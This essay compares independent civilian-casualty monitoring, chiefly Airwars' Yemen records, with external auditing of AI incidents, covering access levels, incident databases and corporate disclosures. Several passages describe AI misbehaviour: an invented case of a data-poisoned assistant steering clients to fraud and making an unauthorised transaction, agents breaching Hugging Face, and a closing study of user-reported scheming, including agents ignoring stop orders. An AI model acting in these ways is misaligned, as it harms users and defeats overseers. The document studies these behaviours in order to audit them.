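# What independent civilian harm monitoring teaches about external auditing of deployed AI

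## Casualty counts, AI incident claims and who checks them

In civilian harm monitoring, independent groups record the deaths and injuries that military operations cause, mostly from evidence anyone can lawfully obtain, such as local news, social media posts, videos and satellite images. External auditing of AI is a younger practice in which people outside a company check its claims about its systems. In both fields, the party involved in the harm holds most of the records, gives the first account of what happened, and has an interest in that account's conclusions.

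Late in 2018 an air strike in Afghanistan killed twelve members of one family, eleven of them children. Reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, took the case to the US military, which denied that any strike had taken place in the area that day. Shown the reporters' findings, the military said that it might have hit the area, but without civilian casualties. After more evidence it admitted the strike and said that civilians had possibly died, according to the Bureau's *Ten years investigating US covert warfare* (2020). A weapon fragment that the reporters traced to the US military had made further denial difficult. Jess Purkiss, who led the work, recalls in the Bureau's *Making the US admit it bombed civilians* that the usual reply was "We have no record of the strike", and that the team very often had nothing to argue back with.

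A Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software took a similar course. Tesla said it did not have key data from the car. The plaintiffs then hired a self-described hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the wreck. Tesla told the court that it had held the data on its own servers all along, The Spokesman-Review reported.

The official count of civilian casualties is the number that the armed force involved accepts. For 2025 the US figure is 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes in Yemen, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. The department accepts an incident when it judges that US forces "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties, and it leaves out civilians it considers to have lost their protection by joining the fighting. Airwars,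 a British monitoring group, found at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents in Yemen during the same campaign. Airwars had referred all three of the accepted strikes to the US military, according to its report *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

The department's and Airwars' counts for individual strikes are close. The department accepts 80 deaths at Ras Isa port, where Airwars counts at least 84, and five from a strike in Sanaa, where Airwars first estimated three to four. Most of the gap between their totals therefore seems to come from incidents the department has not accepted, 15 of which it was still assessing in February 2026. Britain's official count needs far more explanation. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, points out in CIPS's *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth* that the British government says it has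 evidence of killing only one civilian in a decade of operations against the Islamic State group.

### Where the monitors came from

British and American volunteers founded Iraq Body Count in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. *The Iraq Body Count*, an early account of the project in The Nation, quotes the US general Tommy Franks, who had said "We don't do body counts". The volunteers followed the example of Marc Herold, a professor at the University of New Hampshire who had devised a way of counting deaths from press reports. They counted a death after two independent sources had reported it, gave a minimum and a maximum where sources disagreed, and had at least two team members check each result before publication. Iraq Body Count stresses that its figures are a record of documented deaths and not a statistical estimate, so they omit any death that no reporter, hospital,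 morgue or official wrote down.

The Bureau began its drone project in 2010 under the journalist Chris Woods. The United States was then bombing Pakistan covertly and published no data on when it struck or whom it killed, so the Bureau built a database from news reports, legal affidavits, leaked cables and interviews, and required at least three sources for each strike. It later built databases for Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan. In 2016 the White House released a figure of between 64 and 116 civilians killed by drone strikes. The Bureau's own estimate was six times higher. The Bureau says its pressure helped bring about the release, but it relies on unnamed government insiders for this claim.

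The Bureau's checking raised some counts, but it also exposed false claims. Between 2011 and 2012 the Iranian broadcaster Press TV reported dozens of US drone strikes in Somalia, with as many as 1,500 civilian deaths, and the Bureau showed that the strikes were made up. Airwars' *The Covert Drone Wars Archive* records the episode. A monitor that accepted every allegation against an armed force would have added those deaths to its total.

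Fadel Abdulghany founded the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) in June 2011, as violence in Syria spread. The network combines open sources with contacts inside the country and publishes casualty figures daily, according to The Syria Campaign's *SNHR data and reports*. It records violations by every party to the conflict. According to the network's *About Us* page, UN investigators and foreign prosecutors use its files, which it shares under written agreements after assessing the risk and getting the source's consent.

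Woods founded Airwars in 2014 with Basile Simon, a data scientist, to track the US-led war against Islamic State through reports in local languages. In *Exposing the Real Ravages of War*, an essay on the website of Open Society Foundations, one of its funders, Airwars credits Iraq Body Count, the Syrian Network and Syria's Violations Documentation Centre as the groups it learned from. Airwars began to take over the Bureau's monitoring in 2019, and the Bureau closed its project the next year. Airwars now keeps a separate public entry for each incident, with its sources attached.

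### AI incidents and their auditors

*Name it to tame it* explains the definition of an AI incident published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Under this definition, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an AI hazard.

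The term "AI incident" covers much more than what casualty recorders count. The US military defines a civilian casualty as a death or a physical injury, and a recorder who finds a body knows there is something to record. An AI incident can be a crash, but it can also be a discriminatory hiring decision, and people may reasonably disagree over whether that decision was harmful or unlawful.

An AI incident may involve two organisations, the developer that built the system and the deployer that put it to use. If a bank offers its customers an assistant that runs on another company's model, for example, the bank and that company can each blame the other when something goes wrong. Survivors of strikes in Afghanistan met the same difficulty. The US and Afghan air forces both operated there, and Purkiss found that both would either go quiet or issue a denial.

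An external auditor is a person or body outside both developer and deployer that checks their claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes audit firms, standards bodies, researchers and civil society groups. Companies also run internal audits, but outsiders tend not to find these credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) objects to companies "grading their own homework" and proposes that third parties verify the leading developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. A casualty monitor has no such access and starts work without asking anyone's permission. Much of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from people working in the same way, so the term "external auditor" has to cover them as well as auditors with privileged access.

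### Five types of incident claim

An incident claim is a statement by a developer or deployer about an incident. Armed forces make the same types of statement about strikes.

| What the claim is about | Example from war | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it happened | The US military denies any strike in the area that day | A company might answer a complaint by saying that its logs show no such conversation |
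| How many people it affected | The US accepts 80 deaths at Ras Isa port | A bank might say that its assistant misled 40 customers |
| What caused it | The US and Afghan air forces both deny the 2018 strike on the family | Tesla blames the driver for the Florida crash |
| How severe it was | The US reports how many of the victims of a strike in Saada died and how many survived with injuries | A developer might class a security breach as too minor for mandatory reporting |
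| Whether a fix is in place | The US says that all its 2025 operations followed its best practices for protecting civilians | A developer might say that an update has removed the fault |

Each type needs its own evidence. One authentic video can refute a denial that anything happened, but to refute a figure of 40 customers, an auditor needs the full logs or a sound sample of them, because other customers may have been affected without complaining. In the 2018 case, the US military first dropped its claim that there was no strike, then its claim that there were no civilian casualties, and the reporters had to produce new evidence each time.

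Claims about cause are often the hardest to settle because an incident can have several causes. The Florida jury held Tesla responsible for a third of the $129 million in compensatory damages, or $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said that the driver had accepted responsibility "from day one", Michigan Public (2025) reported.

An incident's recorded severity depends on the threshold someone has set, and sometimes on how carefully the figures were reported. The Department of War's table for the Saada strike lists 68 dead and 47 injured, while the department's text gives 47 dead and 68 injured. In AI, the law can set the threshold. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report only "critical safety incidents", a narrow category. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho,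 2026) notes that even the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by autonomous OpenAI agents did not trigger mandatory reporting.

### Three levels of access

How thoroughly an auditor can test these claims depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds the logs and deployment records, which show what users typed, the deployer's standing instructions to the model, the documents the model used and the actions it took. White-box access adds the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced.

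Usage of these terms varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies "grey-box" to limited access to a model's internals, such as its neural activations, and an auditor with that access might never see a log. Logs matter more for incidents because they show what the system did at the time. The definitions above follow Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), who illustrate them in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* with an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction.

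Three parties investigate. The model's developer, with white-box access, traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned examples in the data it used to fine-tune the model. The firm, with grey-box access, finds that a suspect document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. This supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator, with black-box access, can show a pattern of harmful behaviour but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these outcomes themselves and have not tested their scheme on a body of real investigations, so the case only illustrates the logic. It does show a problem, because the party best placed to establish the cause might also be to blame.

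More access helps with some audit questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deep into a model they could look, how many queries they could make and how much computing capacity they had. Queries and capacity mattered more than depth when the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Depth was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both tests used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to a large commercial model. The second task more closely resembles checking an incident claim, where an auditor cannot assume that the records are genuine.

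### Where the two fields differ

A strike is a public event that leaves craters, bodies and witnesses. Tripp observes that almost every major attack now also has a digital footprint, from relatives' posts to journalists' photographs. Outsiders can therefore have evidence that the armed force lacks. The units responsible for the three accepted Yemen strikes interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the area was contested. They relied on intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting. In Somalia, information from civil society groups led the US military to reopen its assessment of a 2018 strike. It had already acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child, and it then accepted a third, that of a teenage boy.

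AI auditors can seldom count on that. A harmful output may have only one witness, the user, and afterwards it may survive only in a company log. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) rightly notes that no single actor sees the whole of a complex system, since users encounter behaviour that never appears in a company's tests. But a user who saw something go wrong rarely has more than a screenshot. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory go first, possibly before the next request. The full text the model was working from usually disappears with the request unless someone has logged it. Weights and training data last longest, and they usually stay with the developer. AI that acts on the physical world is a partial exception. The Florida crash, for example, left a wreck with a chip in it.

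AI auditors have one advantage over casualty monitors, who cannot repeat a strike. Anyone with black-box access to an AI system can give it the same question many times. Repeated tests can show that a failure was not a one-off and roughly how often it occurs. They are weaker evidence about the original event, because the same input can produce different outputs, and the result may also depend on settings, stored documents and the model version.

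The version is the most awkward of these because a developer can change or withdraw a model overnight without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. In the invented case, the regulator learns only later that the developer has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it. Without that link, an auditor who repeats a user's question a week later and gets a harmless answer cannot tell whether the complaint was false or the developer has quietly fixed the model.

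## Incident-by-incident records of civilian deaths

Casualty recording means listing deaths and injuries event by event, with the date, place, source and, where possible, the victims' names. It is slow work, but it lets people dispute specific incidents. An armed force that thinks a monitor's figure is too high can say which strike it disputes, and the monitor can then produce its evidence.

According to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*, the group's archive covers 12,550 incidents and 77,340 deaths in 12 conflicts, with 192,885 preserved items of evidence, or about 15 per incident.

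### How Airwars builds an entry

Researchers go through local-language news and social media every day, log each allegation of civilian casualties, and then collect whatever else they can find on the event. Airwars' *Methodology* lists news agencies, other monitoring groups, residents' Facebook pages, YouTube footage and, occasionally, militant propaganda, which the group labels as such. Researchers also save copies so that readers can still check the material if someone deletes the original. For Amnesty International's *Yemen* (2025), a report on one of the strikes discussed below, Airwars' source record gives the original link, an archived copy, the date and the text.

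The researchers next have to decide which reports describe the same event. Most of the sources that Airwars collected reported that two strikes hit a home in a district of Hodeidah, a port city in Yemen, on the evening of 8 April 2025. Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group that works on the ground, had reported that two strikes hit a home in the same district on 6 April. Airwars treated these as accounts of the same event and noted the different dates in its entry. If they were separate events, the archive is missing one.

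Airwars next records the location, which it labels "exact location" only when images from the scene show the strike there. If a report only names a particular school, the entry says "nearby landmark", because the strike may have hit the building next door. The less precise levels range from street through neighbourhood and town to province. A precise location also helps when Airwars refers an incident to the US military, which wants a date, a time and a specific place before it assesses an allegation.

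The researchers then set a minimum and a maximum toll. The strikes on Ras Isa port on 17 April 2025 show how much work this can take. Al-Masirah, a television channel affiliated with the armed Houthi movement that controls much of northern Yemen, first reported 17 dead and later 22. Over the following days, relatives, colleagues and the Yemen Oil Company posted tributes, which Airwars used to identify 84 dead civilians by name.

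Some names were doubtful. One post put an unfamiliar name under a photograph of a boy already on the list, who may have had a brother there. Another named a man who may have already been listed under a different surname. The researchers included both names in the maximum but not the minimum. The range was 84 to 90 in the version of the entry that Airwars (2025) last updated that June.

### What the grades mean

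Airwars grades every incident by the strength of the public evidence. The table lists the main grades and the number of incidents and deaths under each for US action in Yemen since January 2025. The figures are the overall totals in Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* minus those for earlier presidential terms. That archived page predates the official report of August 2026.

| Grade | What it requires | Yemen since January 2025 |
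|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The armed force has accepted responsibility for the casualties | 30 incidents, 224–270 deaths (together with "fair") |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed strike nearby | Included above |
| Weak | One source, with a confirmed strike nearby | 3 incidents, no deaths |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible, or whether civilians came to harm | 2 incidents, 13–14 deaths |
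| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another party was probably responsible, or there was probably no civilian harm | None |

Airwars' headline estimate of at least 224 deaths covers only incidents graded "confirmed" or "fair". It leaves out the 13 or 14 deaths in contested incidents, where another party may have been responsible. In one Yemen incident with 16 named victims, for example, Airwars (2025) lists both US and Houthi forces as suspects.

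Airwars labels the strike itself separately, as "declared" if the armed force has acknowledged it and "likely" if at least two sources attribute it to that force. The US military declared the Ras Isa strikes the same day, but its statement did not mention civilian harm. Airwars could therefore be sure that the US had bombed the port, but it still had to work out who had died there.

The word "confirmed" is a little misleading because it means the attacker has admitted the deaths. One incident with 84 named victims and a declared strike stayed at "fair" for more than a year because the US military had not yet accepted the deaths. Airwars is at least open about this in its grades. If an outside monitor counted only the AI incidents that companies had admitted, it would just reproduce the companies' own count.

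### Iraq, Syria and the earlier years in Yemen

Airwars' longest comparison with an official count covers the US-led Coalition's bombing of Islamic State in Iraq and Syria since 2014. Airwars lists 3,001 incidents of alleged civilian harm in that campaign. In 2017, after outside pressure, the US accepted that it had killed 105 civilians in a single strike that brought down the building where they were sheltering. The official record is still growing. In its report for 2025, the Department of War accepted eight deaths and 14 injuries from a ground operation with air support at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018. It had found plenty of evidence, including witness interviews and site visits.

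Official practice makes the comparison harder in two ways. The Coalition attributes all civilian casualties to the Coalition jointly, so its figures do not show which country dropped the bomb. Its strike totals are also a poor basis for calculating deaths per strike, because strikes vary so much in size. Airwars points out that the Coalition counts a single strike whether one aircraft drops one weapon on a vehicle or several aircraft drop dozens of weapons on a group of buildings.

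In Yemen from 2009 until January 2025, Airwars found, by the same subtraction, at least 219 civilian deaths in 67 incidents that it graded confirmed or fair. US forces had accepted 13 deaths in three incidents, or about 6% of the deaths and under 5% of the incidents. Some of the difference may arise because the CIA also carried out strikes in Yemen, and the military answers only for its own strikes.

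### The Yemen campaign of 2025

From 15 March to 6 May 2025, the US fought a much larger air campaign in Yemen, this time against the Houthis. The department has since accepted 153 deaths, 71 fewer than Airwars' minimum of 224. The official count may be missing whole incidents, or the two sides may disagree about how many people died in incidents they both accept.

| Incident | Killed, Department of War | Killed, Airwars | Airwars' minimum compared with the official figure |
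|---|---|---|---|
| Home in Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3–4 | 2 lower |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 84–90 | 4 higher |
| Detention centre in Saada, 28 April | 68 | 68 | Equal |
| 27 other incidents | 0 | 69–108 | 69 higher |
| Total | 153 | 224–270 | 71 higher |

Missing incidents account for 69 of the 71 deaths in the gap, or 97%, and disputed tolls account for a net two. With Airwars' maximum figures, the gap grows to 117 deaths, of which missing incidents account for 108, or 92%. Missing incidents therefore explain most of the gap at either end of the range.

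The official count also looks better or worse depending on the unit. The department has accepted 68% of the deaths in Airwars' minimum but only 10% of the incidents. Two very large strikes explain the difference. On average, the three accepted incidents killed about 52 people each, and the other 27 killed between two and three. The incidents the department has not accepted include the strikes on the Hodeidah home, which killed at least 13 people by Airwars' count, and strikes on four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa on 27 April, which Airwars says killed at least 11, eight of them children.

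Some of the missing incidents may still be under assessment rather than rejected. Non-governmental groups reported all 15 incidents that were still under assessment in February 2026, but the department does not identify those incidents. If each matches an Airwars entry, 12 incidents remain that the department has neither accepted nor said it is assessing. The gap could shrink a good deal as the department finishes its assessments.

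The department and Airwars also probably relied on some of the same local reports for the three accepted incidents, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would provide. The department used open-source reporting, and Airwars had referred all three incidents to it. The department's counts of 25, 171 and 47 injured each match one end of Airwars' ranges, which are 16–25, 150–171 and 47–65.

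The outside record helps resolve the department's contradictory figures for Saada. Airwars found 68 dead and at least 47 injured among an estimated 115 people in the building. The department's table also gives 68 dead and is almost certainly right, since only that figure is consistent with the official total of 153.

An AI auditor who split a gap in this way would know what to ask for. Suppose a bank accepts that its assistant misled 40 customers and a consumer group counts 60. If the bank has never looked at the other 20, the auditor should search the logs for them and for anyone else both sides have missed. If the bank has looked at all 20 and decided that none of them were misled, the auditor needs those 20 files and the test the bank applied.

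### The annual report and the boat strikes

The department publishes its count because Section 1057 of the defence authorisation law for 2018 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the congressional defence committees every year on civilians killed or injured by US operations. Few countries publish anything similar. Airwars, one of the groups that pressed for the law, calls the report a positive example of state practice but notes that past editions came late and contained errors. The Department of War estimates that the latest edition cost about $2,450, nearly all of it for labour. That figure is very unlikely to include the cost of the assessments behind the report.

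The totals vary widely from year to year. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon acknowledged two deaths and two injuries for 2024. The Pentagon's report covers only US-operated weapons, so it excludes strikes by partners' aircraft, even those that Americans helped plan. It also carries unresolved incidents over from one year to the next. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) counts 18 still open, including three in Somalia.

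The largest disagreement over 2025 concerns US attacks on small boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and it is not about finding incidents or counting bodies. The attacks began in September, against boats that the US said belonged to drug traffickers, and killed more than 120 people by the end of the year, according to Turse (2026) in *Total Whitewash*. The department's report covers the region, although critics often say it omits the strikes. Its entry there is zero because US Southern Command assessed that no incident had "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties.

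The department does not explain how it reached zero, though it directs readers to the chapter on civilians and combatants in its law of war manual. Its count excludes anyone who has joined the fighting, and the Trump administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists". If the US really is in an armed conflict with trafficking groups and everyone on the boats was fighting for them, the count of zero is correct.

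Critics reject both conditions. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Responsible Statecraft that the dead were "people simply accused of a crime, outside of armed conflict". On this view even a proven smuggler is a civilian, so Human Rights Watch treats the killings as extrajudicial executions. Turse also reports that the administration has offered no evidence for its description of the dead, and that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. The department could accept the officer's statement and still record zero civilian deaths, because "may have been" falls short of "more likely than not". Recording zero for every boat would be much harder to defend without evidence about who was on board.

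Counting these deaths would raise the official total for 2025 from 153 to more than 273. The definition of a civilian therefore affects the year's figure more than the entire gap of 71 between Airwars and the department over Yemen. Better imagery or more witnesses could establish who was on a particular boat, but not whether a smuggler counts as a civilian. An AI auditor would face the same problem with a company that reported no incidents because it had defined "incident" narrowly. To interpret that zero, the auditor would need the company's definition and a list of the events it excluded.

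### Objections to the method

The US military has disputed Airwars' counts for years. *Eroding Transparency* (2020), an Airwars report on Yemen, found at least 86 civilian deaths since 2017. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, largely dismissed the report in 2020 and denied involvement in dozens of the incidents, according to Al-Monitor's *Intel* (2020). Airwars later estimated between 76 and 152 civilian deaths for the same president's term, lowering its minimum by ten. Airwars' figures can therefore fall as well as rise, though this drop does not show that Central Command was right about the dozens of incidents.

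The department complains more generally that media reports alone "can be incomplete or inaccurate" and that outsiders lack its intelligence and operational data. Both points are true, but they count against the monitors only if the monitors' errors run mostly in one direction. People who suspect this usually point to the monitors' sources.

Much of the first information about strikes in northern Yemen comes from Al-Masirah and the health ministry in Houthi territory, and the Houthis have an obvious interest in a high toll. Monitors guard against this mainly by looking for sources with other loyalties. The Yemen Data Project's *Methodology* says the group cross-checks accounts from opposing sides of the war when it has no independent reporting. Airwars publishes its material so that readers can judge it. It also removes material that fails a check, as it did with a photograph in one Sanaa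 incident after finding that it dated from 2020.

Airwars' rules still have a weakness, because "Fair" requires two credible sources but, unlike Iraq Body Count's standard, does not say that they must be independent of each other. At Saada, the toll of 68 came from civil defence crews. Airwars says that Al Jazeera corroborated it, but Al Jazeera may have only repeated the crews' figure. Amnesty's researchers spoke to aid workers who had visited the hospitals and confirmed a large number of casualties, which supports the scale of the toll but not the exact figure. The figure is more credible because the US military, which had its own imagery and intelligence and no wish to exaggerate, later accepted it too.

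Airwars also works remotely, and field research provides a partial check on its counts. Mwatana sent a team to several strike sites and conducted 59 interviews for a study of US air strikes in Yemen since December 2023. It found that the 2025 campaign had killed 208 civilians and injured 341, according to Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). The Yemen Data Project, which relies on open sources as Airwars does, counted at least 238 deaths from 339 US strikes. Three outside counts fall between 208 and 238, all well above the official 153.

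Similar totals can hide large differences over single events. For the Hodeidah home, Mwatana reported four dead, three of them children, while Airwars reports at least 13. Airwars names six of the dead, including a mother and her four young children, so if the two groups were describing the same strikes, Mwatana's figure was too low. The other seven deaths in Airwars' minimum are unnamed and less certain. Field work also limits how many events a group can cover. An earlier 124-page Mwatana study covered twelve events, while Airwars had estimates for 26 at the time.

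Uneven coverage seems a more serious problem than bias, because careful checking cannot fix it. A recorder working from social media finds the deaths that people post about. At Ras Isa, many of the dead worked for a company that published their photographs, and their families had Facebook accounts. The dead at Saada were African migrants, almost all Ethiopian, whom the Houthis had detained. The Saada entry draws on 81 sources but names none of the 68 dead. A card on one body gave the name as "Anonymous". A strike that killed two or three such migrants on a remote road might leave no public trace.

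Airwars calls each entry a snapshot, invites corrections, and publishes separate notes on its methods in particular wars. Airwars' *Research* includes one for the 2026 war in Iran, in which the group tracked harm in 14 countries. These practices don't measure how many incidents the archive is missing, so "at least 224" is best read as a minimum for the deaths that left public evidence, with some uncertainty about individual entries. The true number could be a good deal higher.

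The last common charge is that monitors count fighters as civilians. It has some support, since Airwars has not discounted any of the 152 incidents in its Yemen archive. But strikes with only fighters among the reported dead can go into a separate category for events with no reported civilian harm, which could explain this. When the dead include both fighters and civilians, the researchers separate them. For example, a strike in Sanaa on 13 April 2025 killed between four and six Houthi leaders and members along with one civilian, and Airwars counts one civilian death.

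The 6 April strike on a home in Sanaa is a better test because the evidence conflicted. The strike killed four of Sheikh Saleh Al-Suhaili's children, including an adult son, Jalal. Several local sources called Jalal a civilian. An anti-Houthi account published a picture of a billboard that described him as a lieutenant colonel in the Houthi-run interior ministry, but another writer doubted that the picture was genuine. Airwars left Jalal out of its minimum count of civilian deaths and included him in its maximum, giving a range of three to four. The US military, which had good reason to identify a Houthi officer if it had killed one, accepted five civilian deaths without saying who they were. Airwars now lists five as well.

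## Public records of AI incidents

The nearest AI equivalents to Airwars' archive are three public databases: the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the AIAAIC Repository, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"; and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Most of their entries start with a news story.

### How the databases find incidents

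The AI Incident Database depends on reports people send in. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

Editors then decide what to admit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. At least one source must clearly support the date, system, mechanism and harm. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot counts, but the robot shutting itself down usually doesn't. Editors do not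 rule on whether an allegation is true, so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

The database's contents also depend on where its editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 records that were added between February and April 2026, during a concentrated search of Balkan news and fact-checking sites. Some of the events were years old, including a 2023 fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. A jump in Balkan entries that spring would therefore be weak evidence of when the incidents happened.

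The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions, which its editors review, and it covers controversies and ordinary automation as well as AI incidents. Its records can lack detail. When *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the databases, AIAAIC recorded an incident's year, country, sector and operator, so an auditor trying to find the event in a company's logs would have to get the date and time from the original articles.

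The OECD's monitor uses software in place of contributors and editors, a process described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD does not verify the articles. The monitor took no public submissions as of January 2025, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), though the OECD has been developing a way to accept them.

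Automation makes the monitor broad but repetitive, so its total is not a count of distinct events. In spring 2026 it listed 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

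### How a harm drops out of the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. For example, they say harm seldom passes all six when a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

A harm can go unrecorded at several stages before it reaches a public incident database. Suppose a bank's model turns down a shopkeeper for a loan. The shopkeeper may never detect the harm, because the bank doesn't reveal that it has also refused the neighbours. If the neighbours do discuss their refusals, they still have to work out that a model was responsible and not a strict branch manager. Someone then has to record what happened, and that record has to be kept when the bank next changes its software. The record must also reach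 a person willing to disclose it, and a shopkeeper who can't afford a lawyer may not find a journalist either. If the story appears only in a local paper that no contributor reads, the database is unlikely to include it. Finally, an editor might decide that a statistical pattern without a specific event is outside the database's scope.

The losses multiply, so if half of such harms passed each of the six filters, only one in 64 would reach the database. The actual share passing each filter is probably lower. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is far more likely to be recorded, because police attend and a regulator investigates.

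Casualty recorders face the same filters, as the unnamed migrants at Saada show, but people almost always notice an air strike. The overlap between the AI databases is also a poor guide to what they all miss, because they draw on many of the same articles.

### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) used the three databases to check companies' disclosures. They removed reports without actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. They then examined companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. These filings must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. In 2,230 of the incidents, an SEC-registered company had built or deployed the system, and in 1,901 of those, the company had filings from both before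 and after the incident.

In 950 cases, or half, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in the filing in force when the incident began or in the next one. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, fewer than 2%, in securities filings, though they may have acknowledged others in blog posts or to other regulators.

The other half looks better than it should, because the study matched incidents to filings by type of risk, so a match means only that the company had warned about the same kind of harm. For example, Microsoft's January 2023 filing said "AI algorithms may be flawed", and the study counted this as covering an incident in which Bing's chatbot made things up during long conversations. The sentence would fit almost any error by any Microsoft product. Readers cannot learn from it that an incident took place, whom it affected or whether Microsoft accepts that it happened. Similarly,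 if the Department of War wrote in its annual report that air strikes can kill civilians, it would not be acknowledging the deaths at Ras Isa.

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested looser matches. Their figures show how much the result depends on the standard for a match.

| What counts as a match | Incidents without a match | Share of the 1,901 |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about any harm from AI | 485 | 26% |
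| A warning in the same one of seven broad risk areas | 804 | 42% |
| A warning about the same one of 24 risk types | 950 | 50% |
| A company report of the incident itself | 1,868 | 98% |

Only the last row resembles the comparison between Airwars and the Department of War, in which both sides list specific events.

Companies now disclose more types of risk. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But of the 972 occasions in the study when a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when companies across the market started adding warnings about AI. The improvement therefore seems to reflect a general trend towards such warnings more than candour about particular failures.

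The omissions do not show that companies broke the law, since an incident can seriously harm someone and still be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The study leaves out companies not registered with the regulator, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

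### Collecting evidence from users

Some outside researchers have tried to avoid relying on news coverage. *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for evidence of scheming that users had posted on the social network X. Scheming here means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. The study also counted related behaviour, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop.

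The study collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, each with an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful cases, screened the posts and kept 183,420. The study calls these transcripts, though at that stage many were probably only complaints with an image attached.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9. A claim without evidence scored 2, and a screenshot that might easily show an ordinary error scored 3. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that was more plausibly related to scheming than mundane, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. A score of 7 required verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. The model scored 895 posts at 5 or higher, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. About three-quarters of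 these (516) scored exactly 5. Only 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. The model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is a good result, but the test was too small to settle how many of the 698 are real. Fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5. If the model wrongly gave that score to just one in 500 of the rest, about 365 of the 895 posts that scored 5 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare.

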